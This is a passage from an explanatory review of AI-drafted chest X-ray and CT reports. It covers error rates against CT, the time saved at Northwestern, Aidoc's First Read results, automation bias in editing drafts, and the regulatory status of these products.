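| MAIRA-2 | 88 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| MedVersa | 97 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Lingshu | 43 | 27 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

AIRead reported far more of the effusions and nodules than the radiologists did, but it also reported more that weren't there. It reported 18 more true nodules than they did and 35 more false ones. Some of the false ones would lead to CT scans that patients didn't need. The other models missed most nodules, as in the Kobe University study.

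CT shows many things that an X-ray can't, so nobody could have found all of these abnormalities on the X-rays. Of the 478 X-rays, 156 were read as normal, but only 78 patients had a normal CT. At least half of the patients whose X-rays were read as normal therefore had an abnormal CT.

The CT results also show that RADPEER can overlook false findings. MedGemma's drafts did about as well as the radiologists' reports on important misses, but they reported a lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none (52%). RADPEER's wording is about misses, and a 275-word draft that lists every possibility misses little, though radiologists would have to delete a lot of it. A hospital that chose a model by RADPEER alone could end up with more false alarms than it expected.

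### Drafts in everyday work at Northwestern

Lim and colleagues didn't test what happens when radiologists edit the drafts. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists who edited AI drafts during live clinical care at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois. The team built its own model, which drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body.

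The model receives some of the context that most research models lack. Its input is one large square image, with the new X-rays on the right half and those from one earlier study on the left. The text prompt gives the reason for the exam, the name of the earlier study and the time between the two studies. It also names the radiologist who will read the scan, which should let the model imitate that person's style. A draft took about three seconds and appeared in a template in the usual reporting software, where the radiologist could edit it.

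Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used drafts for 11,980 studies, about four fifths of them chest X-rays. The comparison group was 11,980 studies that the same radiologists had reported just before they began to use the model. The average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a reduction of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true reduction could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. Leaving out any one radiologist made little difference to the result.

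The total time saved is less clear. At 29.4 seconds each, 11,980 studies would save 98 hours. That agrees with Huang and colleagues' estimate of 67 shifts instead of 79, if shifts last eight hours. But they also report a total of just over 63 hours, which is only 19 seconds per study. The 29.4 seconds comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the radiologist and the type of X-ray, and the 63 hours may be an unadjusted sum.

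The median number of words the radiologists changed, added or deleted was equal to 31% of the words in the draft for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, but the time saved did not differ significantly between the two. Rewriting more than half of a draft can evidently be faster than starting from nothing, perhaps because the headings and standard sentences are already in place.

The team didn't assign radiologists or scans at random. Radiologists who never used the model got no faster over the same period, so a general change in the hospitals can't explain the time saved. The choice of scans might explain it, because radiologists had to select the template that contained the draft, and they may have done so more often for simple cases or when the draft looked good. The earlier scans, by contrast, were the most recent consecutive ones, including any difficult cases.

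### Did the edited reports get worse?

Huang and colleagues checked for a loss of quality in two ways. First, other radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half of them written with a draft, without knowing which were which. They scored clinical accuracy on a four-point scale and noted errors of context, extraneous content and omission. Neither the scores nor the errors differed significantly between the two groups. Second, the team counted addenda, the corrections that a radiologist attaches to a report after signing it, and found 16 before the model and 17 with it.

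Both results are reassuring, but neither could rule out a moderate increase in errors. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 5% of reports written without a draft contain a critical error, or 20 in 400. If that rose to 30 in 400 with drafts, the increase could not be distinguished from chance in a simple comparison. The counts of addenda are compatible with anything from about half the former rate to twice it.

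Addenda are also a poor measure of this kind of error, because somebody has to notice the mistake first. If a radiologist leaves "no pneumothorax" in a draft and the patient has a small one that heals by itself, nobody will write an addendum.

Another part of the study shows how often the drafts were wrong about pneumothorax. For about 11 weeks, a program searched the drafts for pneumothoraces large and unexpected enough to need urgent attention, without alerting doctors. The radiologists' final reports on 97,651 imaging studies contained 33 such cases, and the program had flagged 24 of them (72.7%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 56% to 85%.

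In the other nine cases, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of these pneumothoraces as small, suspected or uncertain. Editors are most likely to miss findings like these, because the image is ambiguous and the draft already contains an answer. The 72.7% may also be slightly too high, because the radiologists' reports served as the standard. If a radiologist accepted a false "no pneumothorax" from a draft, the case would not have been counted.

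The same search also found failures of ordinary reading. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later when a senior radiologist saw it. Another patient was in hospital for suspected pneumonia, and the care team learned of the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray. A draft might have prevented both delays, so any harm from accepting a bad draft has to be weighed against the harm from delays like these.

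### Does editing save time elsewhere?

Northwestern's result doesn't apply to every task. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026, 36 of them on chest X-rays. Only 15 looked at clinicians using AI text while drafting, and only five were prospective or took place in real practice.

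The time results are mixed. In a study of brain MRI, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. But when Serapio and colleagues (2024) had a model draft impressions from the findings, radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing each one and changed 12.3 words, compared with 12.2 seconds and 5.7 words for the radiologist baseline. That baseline seems to be editing impressions that radiologists had written. If so, the study shows that the model's text needed more correction than a colleague's, but editing it could still be faster than writing from scratch.

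On safety, the largest set of ratings in the review comes from a chest X-ray study by Hong and colleagues (2025), whose model was probably an early version of AIRead. Readers found a missed abnormality in 18.5% of ratings of the AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of the radiologists' reports. They found a false abnormality in 11.3% of ratings of the AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of the radiologists' reports. Tanno and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to compare AI reports with human ones. At least half of the raters judged the AI report to be as good as the human one or better in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another, though both kinds of report contained errors that could affect care.

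Huang, Zhu and Ni rated the certainty of the evidence on acceptance, preference, safety and workload as very low. They judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias, and the studies measured outcomes so differently that they couldn't combine any of the results. Of 68 technical studies, 66 had a high risk of bias in how they handled failed reports, such as empty or unusable ones. Leaving those reports out makes a model look more accurate and its drafts easier to correct. The review excluded preprints, so it omits some of the newest systems.

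### Aidoc's First Read

The largest evaluation of edited drafts comes from a company. On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read, its program that drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes the study as preliminary and the product as investigational. It covered more than 20,000 cases. Specialists who didn't know which reports had involved First Read rated each one on a scale adapted from RADPEER. ("Peer review" in the announcement refers to these ratings, not to a journal's referees.)

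| Scan | Discrepancy likely to matter, without First Read | With First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

That is 20 fewer such discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-rays. If this holds up, drafts make radiologists more accurate as well as faster. Northwestern's review found no improvement, but it was too small to detect a difference of this size. With 400 reports in each group, a drop from 4.8% to 3.3% would mean 13 discrepancies instead of 19.

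Whether the gap can be credited to the drafts depends mainly on how Aidoc chose the scans for each group. If radiologists decided when to use First Read, or if the better radiologists used it more, the gap could appear even if the drafts didn't help. Random assignment would rule this out. The result should also be broken down by type of error, because total errors could fall if radiologists missed far fewer findings, even if the reports contained a few more invented ones. Reviewers who have only the current scan also can't tell whether a reported change is real.

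### How often are radiologists wrong?

Claims that a model matches radiologists depend on the radiologists' own error rate, and that rate varies enormously with the way researchers measure it. All of these figures are for reports written without AI:

| What counts as an error | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist later added an addendum | Northwestern, X-rays | 0.13% |
| A reviewer found a discrepancy likely to matter | Aidoc's study, chest X-rays | 4.8% |
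| A rater found a serious miss | Seoul emergency department | 13.9% |
| A rater found any important miss | Seoul emergency department | 30.3% |

The second and fourth rows use similar definitions, but their rates differ by a factor of six. The Seoul patients were ill enough to need a CT scan, and the raters had five other reports on the same X-ray that could help them spot a miss. A model's error rate from one study should therefore never be compared with a human rate from another. A program with 10% important misses would be much better than the radiologists judged by the Seoul raters, but twice as bad as those judged by Aidoc's reviewers.

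### Checking the draft or searching the image

A radiologist who starts from a draft can save time by typing less or by spending less time looking at the images. Typing less is harmless, but looking less is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's suggestion instead of checking it. Huang, Zhu and Ni note that this bias is worse when checking is complicated. The 29 seconds saved at Northwestern could come from either, and reporting time alone doesn't show which.

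Automation bias should affect omissions more than false statements. A radiologist who reads a false "small left pleural effusion" in the draft knows where to look, and a glance there may be enough to reject it. If the draft omits a real effusion, the radiologist will find it only by searching the whole image, as if there were no draft.

The Seoul results for effusions show how much this could matter. The table below applies the real counts for the radiologists, AIRead and Lingshu to hypothetical workflows. The last row assumes that the model and the radiologist err independently.

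| Way of working | Effusions reported, AIRead draft | False effusions, AIRead draft | Effusions reported, Lingshu draft | False effusions, Lingshu draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report without a draft | 43% | 3% | 43% | 3% |
| Signs the draft unchanged | 68% | 8% | 21% | 10% |
| Checks the draft's statements but doesn't search the image | At most 68% | At most 8% | At most 21% | At most 10% |
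| Searches the image and keeps every effusion that either one reports | 82% | 10% | 55% | 12% |

A radiologist who checks only what the draft contains can remove false effusions but can't add missing ones. With Lingshu's drafts, that radiologist would report fewer than half as many effusions as without a draft. With AIRead's drafts, the same habit wouldn't cause this loss and might even help, which is a reason to expect over-reliance to grow as models improve. The 82% figure is too optimistic, because small effusions are hard for both the radiologist and the model to detect.

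If this reasoning is right, radiologists will overlook more omissions than false statements, but the difference could be small if most of them habitually search the image first. Northwestern's reviewers recorded omissions and extraneous content separately and found no significant change in either, although 800 reports would be too few to detect a small effect.

An experiment with planted errors could measure the difference directly. Researchers would delete a visible nodule from some drafts, add a false one to others, and count how many errors of each kind the radiologists corrected. They would also need a group working without drafts, because radiologists miss some nodules anyway and only the additional misses can be attributed to the draft. The false nodules would have to be plausible, because radiologists would easily reject any placed where the image is plainly clear, and the experiment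 would then exaggerate the difference.

Checking a comparison such as "unchanged" also takes longer than checking a finding on the current scan, because the radiologist has to open the earlier one. The Northwestern model had received an earlier scan, so its comparisons could draw on it. In a hospital whose model receives only the current scan, the radiologist would have to verify or delete every comparison, and a rule that flags comparisons automatically would help.

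### Regulation and responsibility

In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted First Read a breakthrough designation. Aidoc (2026) describes the product as AI that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that it covers more than 100 findings. The designation gives a product access to priority review, but it isn't a clearance or an FDA judgement that the drafts are safe or accurate. MedTech Dive reports that the agency is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI.

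First Read shares its architecture with an FDA-cleared Aidoc program for abdominal CT, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). That program does triage, helping to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. If it misses a finding, the scan stays in the normal queue and a radiologist still reads it without any suggestion, whereas a draft that misses the finding gives the radiologist a finished text that doesn't mention it. Evidence that the program is safe for triage therefore doesn't establish that First Read is safe for drafting reports.

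AIRead is not cleared or approved for clinical use, and Lim and colleagues say it is for research only. Northwestern used its own model on real patients under a research protocol. An institutional review board approved the protocol and waived patient consent because collecting the data posed minimal risk. The greater risk to a patient would come from a radiologist accepting a wrong draft, which that reason does not address.

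In both First Read and the Northwestern system, a radiologist reviews the draft before it becomes a report. Huang and colleagues compare this to a senior radiologist checking and editing a trainee's report. The comparison is good in that hospitals already know how to organise such work, and the radiologist who signs is answerable for the result. It is weaker as a safety argument, because a trainee has usually looked at the earlier scans and can be asked why an effusion is "stable", while a model may write an equally fluent draft without having had any earlier scan.

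For a regulator, what it tests matters as much as the pass mark. Testing only the drafts, as in Seoul, shows which errors reach the radiologist, but finding out which ones reach the patient requires testing the signed reports. Those results depend on how much time the radiologists had. If a hospital responds to faster reporting by giving each radiologist more scans, radiologists have less time to search each image, and earlier safety results may no longer hold.
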